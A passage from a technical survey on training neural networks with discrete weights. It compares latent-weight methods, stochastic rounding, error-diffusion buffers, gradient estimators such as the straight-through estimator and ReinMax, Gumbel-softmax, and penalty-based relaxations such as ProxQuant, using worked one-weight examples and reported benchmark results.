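| BinaryNet | 41.1% | 40.1% |
| XNOR-Net | 45.9% | 44.2% |
| BiReal-Net | 56.6% | 56.4% |

The margins are small, and the latent-weight figures come from other papers with different training set-ups. The XNOR-Net result is most relevant to the approximation view, because XNOR-Net includes scaling factors meant to bring the binary weights closer to the latent ones, and Bop did better without them.

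### How small the memory can be

Bop stores one real number per weight, compared with two for latent weights trained with momentum and three for those trained with Adam. Stochastic rounding, which stores none, is the naive scheme w ← Q(w − η · g), except that Q rounds up or down at random.

In the one-weight example with η = 0.01, a step from −1 has length 0.013 and the gap to +1 is 2, so the weight flips with probability 0.013/2 = 0.0065. At +1, the probability of flipping back is 0.0035. Over a long run, the weight is at +1 for 65 per cent of the steps, the same share as with a latent weight.

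With stochastic rounding, noise in the slopes removes most of this effect. If each measured slope carries random noise with a standard deviation of 13, as in the earlier illustration, a latent weight adds up the slopes, so the noise averages out and the share at +1 stays at 65 per cent at a low enough learning rate. Stochastic rounding acts on each slope separately, and about half of them point the wrong way, so the share falls to about 51 per cent. A lower learning rate doesn't help, because it reduces both flip probabilities by the same factor.

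Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the learning rate shrinks, the long-run distribution of the weights under stochastic rounding approaches a fixed limit in which every setting keeps some probability, including the bad ones. Ordinary training explores while the learning rate is high and then homes in on a minimum as it falls. Stochastic rounding only explores more slowly. For a 56-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with binary weights, they measured these test errors:

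| Training method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Full precision | 8.10% |
| Latent weights | 8.83% |
| Stochastic rounding, large batches | 19.84% |
| Stochastic rounding | 26.49% |
| Rounding to nearest | 33.56% |

Larger batches help because they average out noise before the step, and there is no memory to average it out afterwards. In another of their networks, stochastic rounding kept changing weights until nearly 40 per cent had a different sign from the one they started with, compared with the 50 per cent that random reassignment would give. With latent weights, the figure never passed 20 per cent. The ternary language model that Zhao and colleagues trained with stochastic rounding shows that the method can still work despite the disadvantage of having no memory.

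A few hidden states per weight may be enough to avoid it. Baldassi, Braunstein and colleagues (2007), in *Efficient supervised learning in networks with binary synapses*, studied the binary perceptron, a single artificial neuron with weights of −1 or +1 that must sort random patterns into two classes. Each weight is the sign of a hidden odd whole number h. Write each pattern as inputs ξ of ±1, with the signs arranged so that the right answer is always a positive total I, the sum of w · ξ over an odd number of inputs. The learning rule, which they obtained by simplifying a method for computing probabilities, has three cases:

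1. If I is greater than 1, change nothing.
2. If I is exactly 1, the answer is right, but a single flipped weight would have made it wrong. For each weight that contributed +1 to the total, move h two further from zero.
3. If I is negative, the answer is wrong. Add 2ξ to every h.

Suppose three weights have h = (1, −1, 3), whose signs give w = (+1, −1, +1). The pattern (+1, +1, +1) gives a total of 1, so the second case applies and changes h to (3, −1, 5) without changing any weight. The pattern (−1, +1, −1) then gives −3, which is wrong, and h becomes (1, 1, 3). Only the second weight flips. The first would have flipped too if its h had not just risen from 1 to 3.

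The method depends on the second case, even though applying it never changes the model immediately. When Baldassi and colleagues removed it, the time to find a solution grew exponentially with the number of weights. When they included it, a neuron with 128,001 weights learned 38,400 patterns after about 35 presentations of each. The rule reached almost 0.7 patterns per weight, against a theoretical limit of about 0.83, when they used a suitable number of hidden states and applied the second case to only 40 per cent of the patterns that qualified.

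The best number of states grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so a neuron with four times as many weights needs only one more bit of memory per weight. Using more states than that made the rule perform worse. Baldassi and colleagues suggest that this happens because some weights get pushed too far from zero to come back, which would also be a reason to clip latent weights.

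Later work has used integer hidden weights in networks with several layers. *Training multi-layer binary neural networks with random local binary error signals* (2024) describes a method that also makes the error signals and weight updates binary. Its accuracy is up to 35 percentage points higher than that of an earlier single-layer method. *BEP* (2025) adds a rule that replaces backpropagation by passing binary error signals back from layer to layer. Both methods need only bitwise logic, counting, and adding or subtracting one.

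Another way to save memory is to keep ordinary backpropagation but count only the signs of the slopes. *Learning Linear Block Codes with Gradient Quantization* (Dufrène, Lampin and Larue, 2025) used this method to design error-correcting codes, which are defined by a matrix of zeros and ones. Each entry has a counter that adds the sign of its slope after every batch. When any counter reaches a threshold (20 or 30, depending on the code), each entry whose counter has reached it is set to the value its counted signs indicate. All the counters then return to zero, because the old slopes were computed for a different code. For codes that carry 16 bits of data in 64, the method did as well as latent weights. At every size tested, every code it learned beat the best of 230,400 random ones.

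Using only the sign of each slope discards its size. In the noise-free one-weight example, a sign counter would flip the weight every 20 steps, so the weight would spend half its time at −1. Noise partly makes up for this, because a stronger slope has the right sign more often. *Convergence for Discrete Parameter Update Schemes* (Wilson, Zanasi and Constantinides, 2025) replaces the counters with random whole-number updates whose odds depend on the slopes. It also proves a convergence bound for this scheme.

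### Error diffusion

Bonin (2026), in *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights*, took a mechanism from printing. To render a grey picture in black and white dots, error diffusion rounds each pixel to black or white and passes the rounding error on to its neighbours, so that the errors add up until they turn another pixel. Bonin's optimiser passes the error forward in time instead. Each binary weight w has a small buffer e that holds the movement that the gradients have called for and the weight has not yet made. In units where the two weight values are 2 apart, one step goes as follows:

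1. Add the new gradient step to the buffer: t = e − η · g.
2. If t has the opposite sign to w and a size of at least 1, flip w and subtract the movement of 2 from t.
3. Clip t to the range from −1 to +1, round it at random to one of the buffer's levels, and store it as the new e.

A 4-bit buffer has 16 levels about 0.133 apart, so in the one-weight example, a step of 0.013 moves the buffer up one level about one time in ten. When Bonin rounded to the nearest level instead, training halted at every buffer size.

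One level must be exactly at the flip threshold of 1. If the highest level is 0.9, a typical step is too small to carry the buffer to 1, and in Bonin's tests no weight flipped in 25 passes through the data. Levels reaching 1.5 also did harm. On a small classification task, moving the outer levels to exactly 1 raised accuracy from 33.1 to 52.3 per cent with 2-bit buffers and from 53.2 to 56.4 per cent with 4-bit buffers. The same correction raised the accuracy of a 4-bit version of Bop from 46.5 to 57.0 per cent, matching the full-precision version.

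Latent-weight training with Adam keeps 97 bits per weight: 32 for the latent weight, 64 for the two running averages and 1 for the sign. Error diffusion keeps the sign and a buffer of 2 to 8 bits, which makes 3 to 9. Bonin compared them on small Transformers that learned to predict the next character of Shakespeare, with about 97 per cent of the parameters binary in the middle-sized model. The table gives the loss per character on held-out text:

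| Training state per weight | Width 128, 2,000 steps | Width 256, 2,000 steps | Width 512, 2,000 steps | Width 256, 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent weights, 97 bits | 1.971 | 1.712 | 1.576 | 1.556 |
| 8-bit buffer, 9 bits | 2.065 | 1.851 | 1.755 | 1.583 |
| 4-bit buffer, 5 bits | 2.076 | 1.855 | 1.808 | 1.681 |

After 2,000 steps, the 8-bit buffer trailed latent weights by 4.8, 8.1 and 11.4 per cent as model size increased. At convergence, after 50,000 steps, it trailed by 1.7 per cent. The long runs also used binary activations, and there was only one run of each, so the last column shows that the gap becomes small but not its exact size. The latent weights used Adam while the buffers used plain gradient steps, so the comparison changes the optimiser as well as the precision.

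On larger text collections, with models of up to 19 million parameters (not counting the largest embedding tables), the 8-bit buffer finished between 2.3 per cent better and 2.9 per cent worse than latent weights, but only with a limit on the size of each step. Without the limit, many weights in the first layers suddenly flipped in some runs, and the gap at the largest size reached 10 per cent or more. The 4-bit buffer fell further behind as models grew, and on Wikipedia text it was up to 18 per cent worse than the 8-bit buffer. The spacing between its levels is about twenty times the distance a typical weight moves in one step, so the noise from random rounding drowns out the gradient.

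The small buffer makes it practical to keep training a binary model on the device that runs it. Bonin adapted a 19-million-parameter model to new text on an ordinary processor within 275 MB of training memory. Latent-weight training needed 325 MB and reached a slightly lower loss, 1.496 compared with 1.513.

### Whether this is the same algorithm in other words

Some of these methods are equivalent to latent-weight training. Bop with a threshold of zero sets each weight to the opposite sign of its average slope. Quist and colleagues derive that latent-weight training with plain gradient steps and weight decay does the same, if the latent weights start at zero and nothing clips or rescales them. They also ran both forms with matching settings and got matching results. Helwegen and colleagues accept that the two are mathematically similar.

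Error diffusion also has a latent weight, although it doesn't store it as one number. Let v = w + e. A gradient step changes e, and therefore v, by the same amount. A flip from −1 to +1 adds 2 to w and subtracts 2 from e, so v stays the same. The flip happens when e reaches 1 while w is −1, which is when v reaches zero. So w is the sign of v, and v receives ordinary gradient steps. Bonin changed the precision of v and how far it can drift. He also tested a small integer latent weight with stochastic rounding. It matched the buffer at every memory size, with 56.2 per cent accuracy against the buffer's 56.3 at 9 bits, and 52.1 against 52.3 at 3 bits. Bonin doesn't claim that the buffer is more accurate.

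The memory view has practical uses even where the algorithms are identical. It reveals settings that have no effect. Quist and colleagues reduced seven settings to three, and on an audio task their version needed about ten fewer training runs to find good values. The memory view also suggested that the record could shrink to a few bits, which is less obvious if you think of the latent weight as the real model.

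Bop and the latent-weight rule behave differently once the threshold is above zero. In the one-weight example, Bop then settles at +1, while a latent weight keeps flipping indefinitely. Helwegen and colleagues found that a network overfitted with a zero threshold, its validation accuracy falling substantially over time, and that a small positive threshold prevented this. But the threshold may not be essential. Quist and colleagues used none, smoothed the slopes twice and lengthened the memory as training went on. Their method reached 69.7 per cent on ImageNet, close to the 69.4 and 70.5 per cent of two-stage latent-weight methods that need more computation. The second case in the rule of Baldassi and colleagues is a clearer departure, because it adds inertia after correct answers, when an error-driven update would leave the hidden numbers unchanged.

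A network that learns one task after another usually forgets the earlier ones. Protecting large latent weights should reduce this forgetting only if a weight's size records its importance. Laborieux and colleagues tested this by reducing every update that would pull a latent weight towards zero, with larger reductions for larger weights. Updates fell to about 24 per cent of their strength at size 1 and 2 per cent at size 2. They then trained a binary network on six versions of a handwritten-digit task in turn, each with the pixels scrambled differently. After the sixth version, accuracy on the first was 96.9 per cent, compared with 9.2 per cent with ordinary updates. In a full-precision network of the same shape, the same rule never kept more than three of the six tasks above 90 per cent. There, the size of a weight is part of the computation, and a large weight is not necessarily one that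 the earlier tasks depend on.

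## Training probabilities over discrete weights

Training can treat each discrete weight as a random draw and adjust the probabilities of its possible values. These probabilities can change by small amounts, unlike the weights themselves. Training then minimises the expected loss, which is the average loss over all possible weight settings, weighted by their probabilities. The expected loss is a smooth function of the probabilities, so ordinary gradient descent applies to it.

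In the one-weight example, let p be the probability that w is +1. The loss is 0.245 at +1 and 0.845 at −1, so the expected loss is

0.245p + 0.845(1 − p) = 0.845 − 0.6p

The slope is −0.6 at every p. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step raises p by 0.006, so p rises from 0.35 to 1 in 109 steps. The weight is then certain to be +1 and stays there, whereas the two-level scheme kept it at +1 for only 65 per cent of the steps.

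### Why the minimum is a definite setting

Suppose there are N binary weights, drawn independently, and weight i is +1 with probability pᵢ. If every probability except pᵢ stays fixed, the expected loss is

F = pᵢ · A + (1 − pᵢ) · B

where A is the expected loss when weight i is +1 and B is the expected loss when it is −1. Because the draws are independent, neither A nor B depends on pᵢ. F is therefore a straight line in pᵢ, and a straight line between 0 and 1 is lowest at one of its ends.

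From any set of probabilities, we can move p₁ to 0 or 1, whichever gives the lower F, then do the same for p₂, and so on. No move raises F, and after N moves every probability is 0 or 1, which specifies a single weight setting. The loss of that setting is therefore no higher than the F we started with. F is also an average of losses, so it cannot fall below the lowest loss of any setting. The smooth problem and the discrete problem therefore have the same minimum.

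This doesn't make the minimum easy to find. Any setting that every single flip would make worse is a local minimum of the expected loss. Suppose two weights give a loss of 0 when both are +1, 1 when both are −1, and 2 when they differ. The expected loss is

1 + p₁ + p₂ − 3p₁p₂

and its slope for p₁ is 1 − 3p₂. If both probabilities start at 0.5, the slopes are −0.5 and descent goes to the best setting. If both start at 0.3, the slopes are +0.1, and descent ends with both weights at −1 and a loss of 1.

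The exact gradient also takes too long to compute. The slope for pᵢ is A − B, and A and B are each averages over 2^(N−1) settings of the other weights, so computing it takes as long as trying every setting. Training has to estimate the slope from random draws instead. Drawing the weights and differentiating the resulting loss gives zero, because a tiny change in a probability almost never changes which value is drawn. Researchers have found several estimation methods that avoid this problem, and they differ in bias (the error that remains after averaging many estimates) and variance (how widely single estimates scatter).

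### Using only the value of the loss

The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, multiplies the loss of a draw by the slope of the draw's log-probability:

estimate = L(w) · ∂ log P(w)/∂p

For one binary weight, the second factor is 1/p if the sampled value is +1 and −1/(1 − p) if it is −1. In the example, where p = 0.5, the estimate is 0.49 or −1.69 with equal probability, which averages to the correct −0.6. The estimator is unbiased for any loss, including one that has no slope. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons* (2013) points out that it doesn't need backpropagation and only requires sending the loss value to every unit.

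This estimate has high variance. Subtracting a constant, such as the average loss, from L(w) leaves the average estimate unchanged and usually reduces the variance. With one weight at p = 0.5, subtracting the average loss removes the variance entirely, because both possible values of the weight then give an estimate of −0.6. With many weights it helps much less, because the loss of each draw depends on all of them. Suppose the total loss is the sum of 10,000 copies of the one-weight loss, each with its own weight at p = 0.5. The slope for each weight is still −0.6, but a single estimate has a standard deviation of about 60, even with the best constant subtracted. Averaging about 10,000 draws reduces the standard deviation to the size of the slope, and the number of draws needed grows in proportion to the number of weights.

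Refined estimators reduce the noise in the gradient estimates, but sometimes not enough. In tests on binary variables, *Gradient Estimation for Binary Latent Variables via Gradient Variance Clipping* (2022) found that two improved unbiased estimators often failed to converge. Shekhovtsov, Yanush and Flach (2020), in *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks*, argue that a small bias is worth accepting if it greatly reduces the variance.

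### Where the straight-through estimator comes from

The STE is one such biased estimator. Shekhovtsov and Yanush (2020), in *Reintroducing Straight-Through Estimators as Principled Methods for Stochastic Binary Networks*, derive it from an unbiased estimator that measures each weight's effect separately. Draw all the weights, then compare the loss with what it would be if only weight i flipped. The slope for pᵢ is the average of

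wᵢ · (L(w) − L(w with wᵢ flipped))

This needs an extra forward pass for every weight. To avoid that, Shekhovtsov and Yanush predict the effect of the flip from the slope at the current setting:

L(w) − L(w with wᵢ flipped) ≈ 2wᵢ · ∂L/∂wᵢ

Since wᵢ² is 1, the estimated slope for pᵢ becomes 2 · ∂L/∂wᵢ, which a single backward pass computes for all the weights. If a latent weight vᵢ sets the probability by pᵢ = (vᵢ + 1)/2, the estimated slope for vᵢ is half as large, ∂L/∂wᵢ. This is the *BinaryConnect* update with the stochastic quantiser. Clipping vᵢ to the range from −1 to +1 keeps pᵢ between 0 and 1.

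A latent weight is then a probability in different units. Shekhovtsov and Yanush gave this part of their paper the heading "Latent Weights do Exist!" in reply to Helwegen and colleagues. If a logistic curve links v to p instead, the same update is a step of mirror descent, a form of gradient descent suited to constrained quantities such as probabilities. The derivation fits the deterministic quantiser less well, because always using the more likely value instead of a random draw adds a further error, which shrinks as the probabilities approach 0 or 1.

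When the weights are random, the STE's only approximation is to predict the effect of flipping a weight from the slope of the loss. It is therefore unbiased if the loss is linear in each weight separately. The one-weight loss isn't linear, because it contains the term ½w². For that loss, the average STE slope for p is 4p − 2.6, which is zero at p = 0.65, so the two-level scheme hovers at 65 per cent. Above 0.65 the STE pushes p back down, although the true slope is still −0.6.

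Since w² equals 1 at both allowed values, the loss ½(w − 0.3)² can be replaced by 0.545 − 0.3w, which has the same value at each. With this version, the STE gives exactly −0.6 on every draw. Shekhovtsov and Yanush give the corresponding correction for squared-error losses of a linear layer. The STE therefore depends on the shape of the loss between the allowed values, which the discrete model never uses. They take an extreme example from earlier work, in which x can be 0 or 1 and the loss is x − sin(2πx). The loss is 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, but its slope at both points is about −5.3, so the STE always pushes x towards 1, the worse value.

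Computing the rewritten loss is intractable for most networks, but the STE becomes more accurate when each variable has less influence. Shekhovtsov and Yanush show that if n binary variables feed a randomly initialised layer with normalised weights, flipping one variable changes the slope by at most an amount proportional to 1/√n. They tested the estimators on text autoencoders whose compressed codes had 8, 64 or 256 random bits. The biased estimators consistently produced wrong directions with few bits, and all of them improved with more. Switching to an unbiased estimator after 1,000 passes through the data quickly lowered the loss further, most visibly with 8 and 64 bits. This suggests using the STE for most of training, then switching to an unbiased estimator at the end to correct the accumulated bias.

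### A second-order correction

Liu, Dong and colleagues extended the analysis to choices among any number of options in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023). They showed that the STE's prediction matches that of Euler's method, which follows a curve using only the slope at its starting point. Heun's method averages the slopes at both ends and is more accurate. It is exact for a quadratic loss, as *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) notes. In the example, the slopes at the two ends, 0.7 and −1.3, average −0.3, and multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives −0.6.

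Liu and colleagues' estimator, ReinMax, gets this result on average from a single draw by giving more weight to slopes at rarer values. For one binary weight, its estimate for p is ∂L/∂w divided by the probability of the value drawn. At p = 0.9, where the true slope is −0.6, the estimators compare as follows:

| Estimator | If +1 comes up (90%) | If −1 comes up (10%) | Average | Standard deviation |
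|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score function | 0.27 | −8.45 | −0.6 | 2.6 |
| Score function, average loss subtracted | −0.07 | −5.40 | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| STE | 1.40 | −2.60 | +1.0 | 1.2 |
| ReinMax | 0.78 | −13.00 | −0.6 | 4.1 |

The STE's gradient estimate has the least noise but the wrong sign on average, while ReinMax's is correct on average but has the most noise. In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) measured the same trade-off in an image autoencoder with discrete codes, where the standard deviation was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the STE. Their variants reduce the noise by averaging over extra random samples, but take about three times as long to compute.

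One of Liu and colleagues' tests closely resembles the running example. It has 128 variables that can be 0 or 1, each with a target of 0.45. The STE did poorly, while ReinMax came close to the optimum. On handwritten digits, in autoencoders with six code sizes, ReinMax's training loss averaged 103.2, compared with 116.7 for the STE, and it added almost no overhead. REINFORCE-style methods still did better on simpler problems, with large batches and few variables. The autoencoder results concern random choices inside a network, so they are only indirect evidence about weights.

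### Blending the options

A ternary weight has three options, and finer grids have more. Training can keep a score ℓ for each option and make its probability proportional to exp(ℓ), a rule known as softmax. To draw an option with exactly these probabilities, add independent noise g from a Gumbel distribution to each score and take the option with the highest total. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation keeps the noise but replaces the single winner with a blend of the options d₁, d₂ and so on:

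w̃ = Σ dₖ · softmax((ℓₖ + gₖ)/τ)

The noise doesn't depend on the scores, so backpropagation can pass through the formula. The temperature τ controls how much the options mix, and as τ approaches zero, the blend approaches a single option.

The method is biased because it measures the loss at blended weights. In the one-weight example at even odds and a temperature of 1, w̃ is spread evenly between −1 and +1 and has an average loss of 0.212, whereas a binary draw at the same odds has an expected loss of 0.545. The blended average is also lower than the loss of 0.245 at +1, so minimising the blended loss at that temperature does not lead to +1. Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but raises the variance. At a temperature of 0.1, about three quarters of the blends lie within 0.01 of −1 or +1 and have almost no slope, while the rest have large slopes.

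Many methods therefore start at a high temperature and lower it during training. *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026) lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.01 to learn ternary coefficients for logical operations, a task on which it reports that the STE failed to converge. A method can also use the winning option in the forward pass and the blend of options only to compute gradients. Shah and colleagues also set separate temperatures for the random draw and the gradients, and leave Gumbel noise out of the gradients. In a network with two layers of 200 binary units, the best temperatures were 0.1 for the draw and 0.7 for the gradients, so the draws were nearly deterministic.

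*GSQ* (Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues, 2026) applies Gumbel-softmax to large language models. The method starts from the GPTQ rounding of a trained model and adjusts scores for each weight's options so that the outputs of each part of the model stay close to those of the original model. With weights of about 2 bits, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 68.6 per cent on five standard tests, compared with 63.8 per cent for the best competing method with a similarly simple grid and 73.7 per cent for the full-precision model.

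Dadgarnia and colleagues also reduced most of the weights of Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, from 4 bits to 2. The smaller model did better than the original on a programming test but fell from 89.3 to 76.6 per cent on difficult science questions. They attribute this partly to adjusting the model on text that was mostly mathematics and code.

The scores take up two to five times as much memory as the weights, so Dadgarnia and colleagues optimise the model one part at a time. The method failed when the initial assignments were random. It improves a rounding that is already good, and the results do not show that Gumbel-softmax could train such a model from scratch.

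### Replacing many draws with one Gaussian

Shayer, Levi and Fetaya (2017), in *Learning Discrete Weights Using the Local Reparameterization Trick*, avoid drawing individual weights. If many independent random weights contribute to a unit's weighted sum, the central limit theorem makes the sum follow roughly a bell curve. For inputs hⱼ and binary weights with means μⱼ = 2pⱼ − 1, the curve has

mean m = Σ μⱼhⱼ and variance s² = Σ (1 − μⱼ²)hⱼ²

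Training draws one standard Gaussian number ε for each unit and uses m + s · ε as the sum. Both m and s are smooth functions of the probabilities, so backpropagation works as usual. Drawing one random number per unit instead of one per weight also reduces the variance of the estimate.

The method gives the exact expected loss in the running example, even though the distribution of a single binary weight looks nothing like a bell curve, because the average of a quadratic loss depends only on the weight's mean and variance. The slope through the mean is μ − 0.3, the same as the STE's average slope for the latent weight. The slope through the variance adds −μ, giving the correct total of −0.3. The STE leaves out this variance term here, so it misses the benefit of making the weight less random.

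On CIFAR-10, Shayer and colleagues reached a test error of 6.8 per cent with binary weights and 6.7 per cent with ternary ones, against 6.6 per cent at full precision. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where the error was 40.1 per cent with binary weights and 36.5 per cent with ternary ones, against 30.4 per cent at full precision. On ImageNet, one latent-weight method did slightly better with binary weights, at 39.2 per cent, and another did worse with ternary ones, at 38.2 per cent. Shayer and colleagues started from trained full-precision weights, which may explain part of their success. In a short trial on CIFAR-10 from the same starting point, training with Gumbel-softmax worked much less well.

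Their training sometimes needed a penalty to reach the right amount of randomness. Many binary weights got stuck near p = 0.5, and a small penalty on such values pushed them towards 0 or 1. Ternary weights could become certain too early, which left few random terms in each sum. The bell curve then no longer fitted and the gradients began to vanish, so the penalty had to favour randomness instead. *On the role of synaptic stochasticity in training low-precision neural networks* (Baldassi, Gerace and colleagues, 2017) used a similar Gaussian formula and found that the probabilities in a single binary neuron can settle without such a penalty.

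### The Bayesian learning rule

Meng, Bachmann and Khan (2020), in *Training Binary Neural Networks using the Bayesian Learning Rule*, add a penalty for moving away from a prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data. Their prior gives −1 and +1 even odds. They describe each weight by λ = ½ log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at even odds and grows without limit as p approaches 1. With F as the expected loss summed over the training examples, μ = 2p − 1 and a learning rate α, the update is

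λ ← (1 − α) · λ − α · ∂F/∂μ

The slope is taken with respect to μ, but the update is applied to λ. The two-level scheme has a similar mismatch, but here the mismatch follows from a stated objective. The factor 1 − α makes λ a moving average of past slopes, like the one in Bop.

If the running example's loss applies to each of N training examples, ∂F/∂μ is −0.3N and λ settles at 0.3N, so p is 0.77 with two examples and 0.998 with ten. The penalty keeps the minimum away from the corner, but its effect shrinks as N grows.

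Meng and colleagues estimate the slope with Gumbel-softmax, so their method has the same bias and noise. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, their method reached 73.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.9 for the STE, 69.6 for Bop and 74.8 at full precision. They also used the distribution learned on one task as the prior for the next, which reduced forgetting of earlier tasks. Shekhovtsov and Yanush object that in the large-scale experiments the algorithm reduces to a different, non-Bayesian rule. If so, the accuracy figures are little evidence for the Bayesian derivation.

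### Rounding the distribution at the end

To produce one discrete model, training must turn the probabilities into definite values. By the corner argument, at least one setting of the weights has a loss no higher than the expected loss, but taking the more likely value of each weight may not find it. Suppose two weights are each independently +1 with probability 0.6, and the loss is 1 if both are +1 and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is 0.36, but taking the more likely value of each weight sets both to +1, which gives a loss of 1.

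Fixing the weights one at a time avoids this. The expected loss is 0.6 with the first weight at +1 and 0 with it at −1, so −1 is the right choice. The final loss is never higher than the initial expected loss. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) proposes this procedure as the ideal way to finish training a network whose units each choose a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Doing it exactly requires averaging over all combinations of the remaining choices, which again takes too much computation.

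High confidence in each choice is not enough either. If 1,000 weights are each 99.9 per cent certain, all of them take their likelier value in only 37 per cent of draws. Gerlach proves that a gate network can reach the best possible blended loss with every gate as close to certain as one likes, and that its loss can still rise by a fixed amount when each gate takes its most probable option. The corner argument doesn't apply to these networks because they usually average gate outputs instead of losses.

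*Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) gives an example of how such blending can mislead. A unit puts weight 0.4 on copying its first input, 0.3 on copying its second and 0.3 on OR. For the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), it outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. These outputs are closest to OR, but the most probable gate copies the first input. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reduces the mismatch by adding Gumbel noise and using a single gate per unit in the forward pass, so the training loss is computed on a discrete network.

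Gerlach instead fixes the gates gradually during training, using the slopes to predict how each choice will change the loss. In tests on CIFAR-10, these predictions were reliable for a unit's most probable gate, which usually changed the unit's output only a little. They were unreliable for the gate with the best predicted effect, because it often changed the output too much for a slope to predict the result.

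Another option is to keep the distribution and average the predictions from several draws. In Shekhovtsov and Yanush's image classifier, whose weights and activations were both random, averaging ten draws raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.6 to 90.6 per cent. This required running the network ten times for each image, which loses much of the saving that discrete weights were meant to provide.

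## Relaxing the discrete constraint and tightening it gradually

Training probabilities over discrete weights relies on random draws and noisy estimates. A simpler relaxation lets each weight take intermediate values, where the loss has an ordinary gradient, and gradually tightens the constraint until only the allowed values remain. Its advocates want the updates to reduce a definite continuous objective, which the two-level scheme lacks. Their objective includes a setting that controls how strongly it favours discrete weights, and they raise that setting during training. Mathematicians call this a homotopy method.

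### A penalty on intermediate values

*ProxQuant* (Bai, Wang and Liberty, 2018) argues that slopes measured only at −1 and +1 may not contain enough information for training. It compares two losses that amount to |w + 0.5| and |w − 0.5|. Both have a slope of −1 at w = −1 and +1 at w = +1, so the two-level scheme behaves identically on them. But −1 is the better setting for the first loss and +1 for the second, so the scheme must get one of them wrong. The slopes of the two losses differ only between −0.5 and 0.5, where the scheme never measures them.

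Their method keeps one real-valued weight and adds the penalty λ·|1 − |w|| to the loss. The penalty is zero at −1 and +1 and rises to λ at zero, so its graph is shaped like a W. Each training step has two parts:

1. Measure the slope of the loss at the real-valued weight and take an ordinary gradient step.
2. Move the weight a distance of η · λ towards −1 or +1, whichever is nearer, and stop there if it arrives.

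The second part is a proximal step. If the gradient step ended at u, the proximal step picks the w that minimises ½(w − u)² + ηλ·|1 − |w||, balancing closeness to u against a smaller penalty. With ηλ = 0.1, a weight at 0.6 moves to 0.7 and a weight at 0.95 moves to exactly 1. A squared penalty would move each weight by a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, so the weights would approach ±1 without reaching it. If λ is very large, the proximal step rounds each weight to ±1, and the method becomes the naive scheme that stalls. Bai and colleagues therefore start with a small λ and raise it in proportion to the number of steps.

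### Tightening too early

In the running example, the objective becomes

½(w − 0.3)² + λ·|1 − |w||

Between 0 and 1 its slope is w − 0.3 − λ, so the minimum moves right from 0.3 as λ grows and reaches +1 at λ = 0.7. Between −1 and 0 the slope is w − 0.3 + λ. Once λ exceeds 0.3, this slope is positive just to the left of zero, so a negative weight can no longer cross zero. A second minimum then forms on the negative side and moves left as λ grows, reaching −1 at λ = 1.3.

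| λ | Minimum on the positive side | Minimum on the negative side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.0 | 1 | −0.7 |
| 1.3 or more | 1 | −1 |

The result depends on how fast λ rises. Suppose the weight starts at −1 with a learning rate of 0.01. If λ rises by 0.001 per step, the weight crosses zero after about 190 steps, reaches +1 around step 800 and stays there. If λ rises by 0.002 per step, the weight reaches only −0.10, then returns to −1 by about step 750 and stays there. The objective is still lower at +1, but gradient descent cannot reach it because the objective rises between −1 and +1 before it falls. In a network, each weight has its own slopes and curvature, and one schedule has to work for all of them.

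In the running example, the weight settles under the penalty if the schedule is slow enough, but it cannot settle under the two-level scheme. Bai and colleagues prove that a set of binary weights is a resting point of the two-level scheme only if every nonzero slope has the opposite sign to its weight. Neither of the weight's two possible values meets this condition.

The convergence proof for ProxQuant assumes a fixed λ, a smoothed version of the W, and slopes computed on all the data. It shows only that training approaches a point where the objective is nearly flat. In the running example at λ = 2, that point could be either −1 or +1.

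For image classifiers on CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues started from trained full-precision networks, rounded every weight after 200 of the 300 passes through the data, and used the remaining passes to let the normalisation layers adjust. The 56-layer binary network trained with ProxQuant had a test error of 7.70 per cent, against 7.97 for *BinaryConnect* and 6.54 at full precision. Across four network sizes, ProxQuant's error was on average 0.2 percentage points lower than that of *BinaryConnect*. They also trained a small language model and measured its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next word better. With plain binary weights, the perplexity was 288.5 for ProxQuant and 372.2 for *BinaryConnect*, both far from the full-precision model's 88.5. When each row of weights had its own scale, the STE did slightly better than ProxQuant, with 104.7 against 106.2.

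### Sharpening a smooth step

Another relaxation replaces the sign function with a smooth curve such as

w = tanh(k · v)

This S-shaped curve runs from −1 to +1 and approaches the sign function as the sharpness k grows. Many papers use a temperature instead, which is 1/k and falls during training. Ordinary backpropagation works because the curve has a slope everywhere. In the running example, the slope for v is

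(w − 0.3) · k · (1 − w²)

The last factor is nearly zero when w is close to −1 or +1. At v = −0.3, the slope is −0.54 for k = 1, −0.13 for k = 10 and −0.000002 for k = 30. A curve that sharpens too early therefore leaves the weight stuck at the wrong value, much as the W penalty does.

Sharpening slowly can instead leave the weight at a value that isn't discrete. The curve can produce every value between −1 and +1, so the lowest loss is at w = 0.3 at any sharpness. If training keeps up as k rises, v shrinks towards zero and w stays at 0.3. The weight becomes discrete only if k rises too quickly for v to follow. For example, if v has settled at 0.31 with k = 1 and k then jumps to 30, w is practically +1 and the slope there is too small to bring it back. The probability methods avoid this because the expected loss always has a minimum at a definite setting.

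Spallanzani, Leonardi and Benini obtain such curves in *Training Quantised Neural Networks with STE Variants* by adding random noise to the input of a step function and averaging the output. With noise spread evenly between −1 and +1, the average of the sign function is a straight line of slope 1 that levels off at both ends. The clipped STE uses the slope of this function. Logistic noise gives the tanh curve, and reducing the noise makes it steeper.

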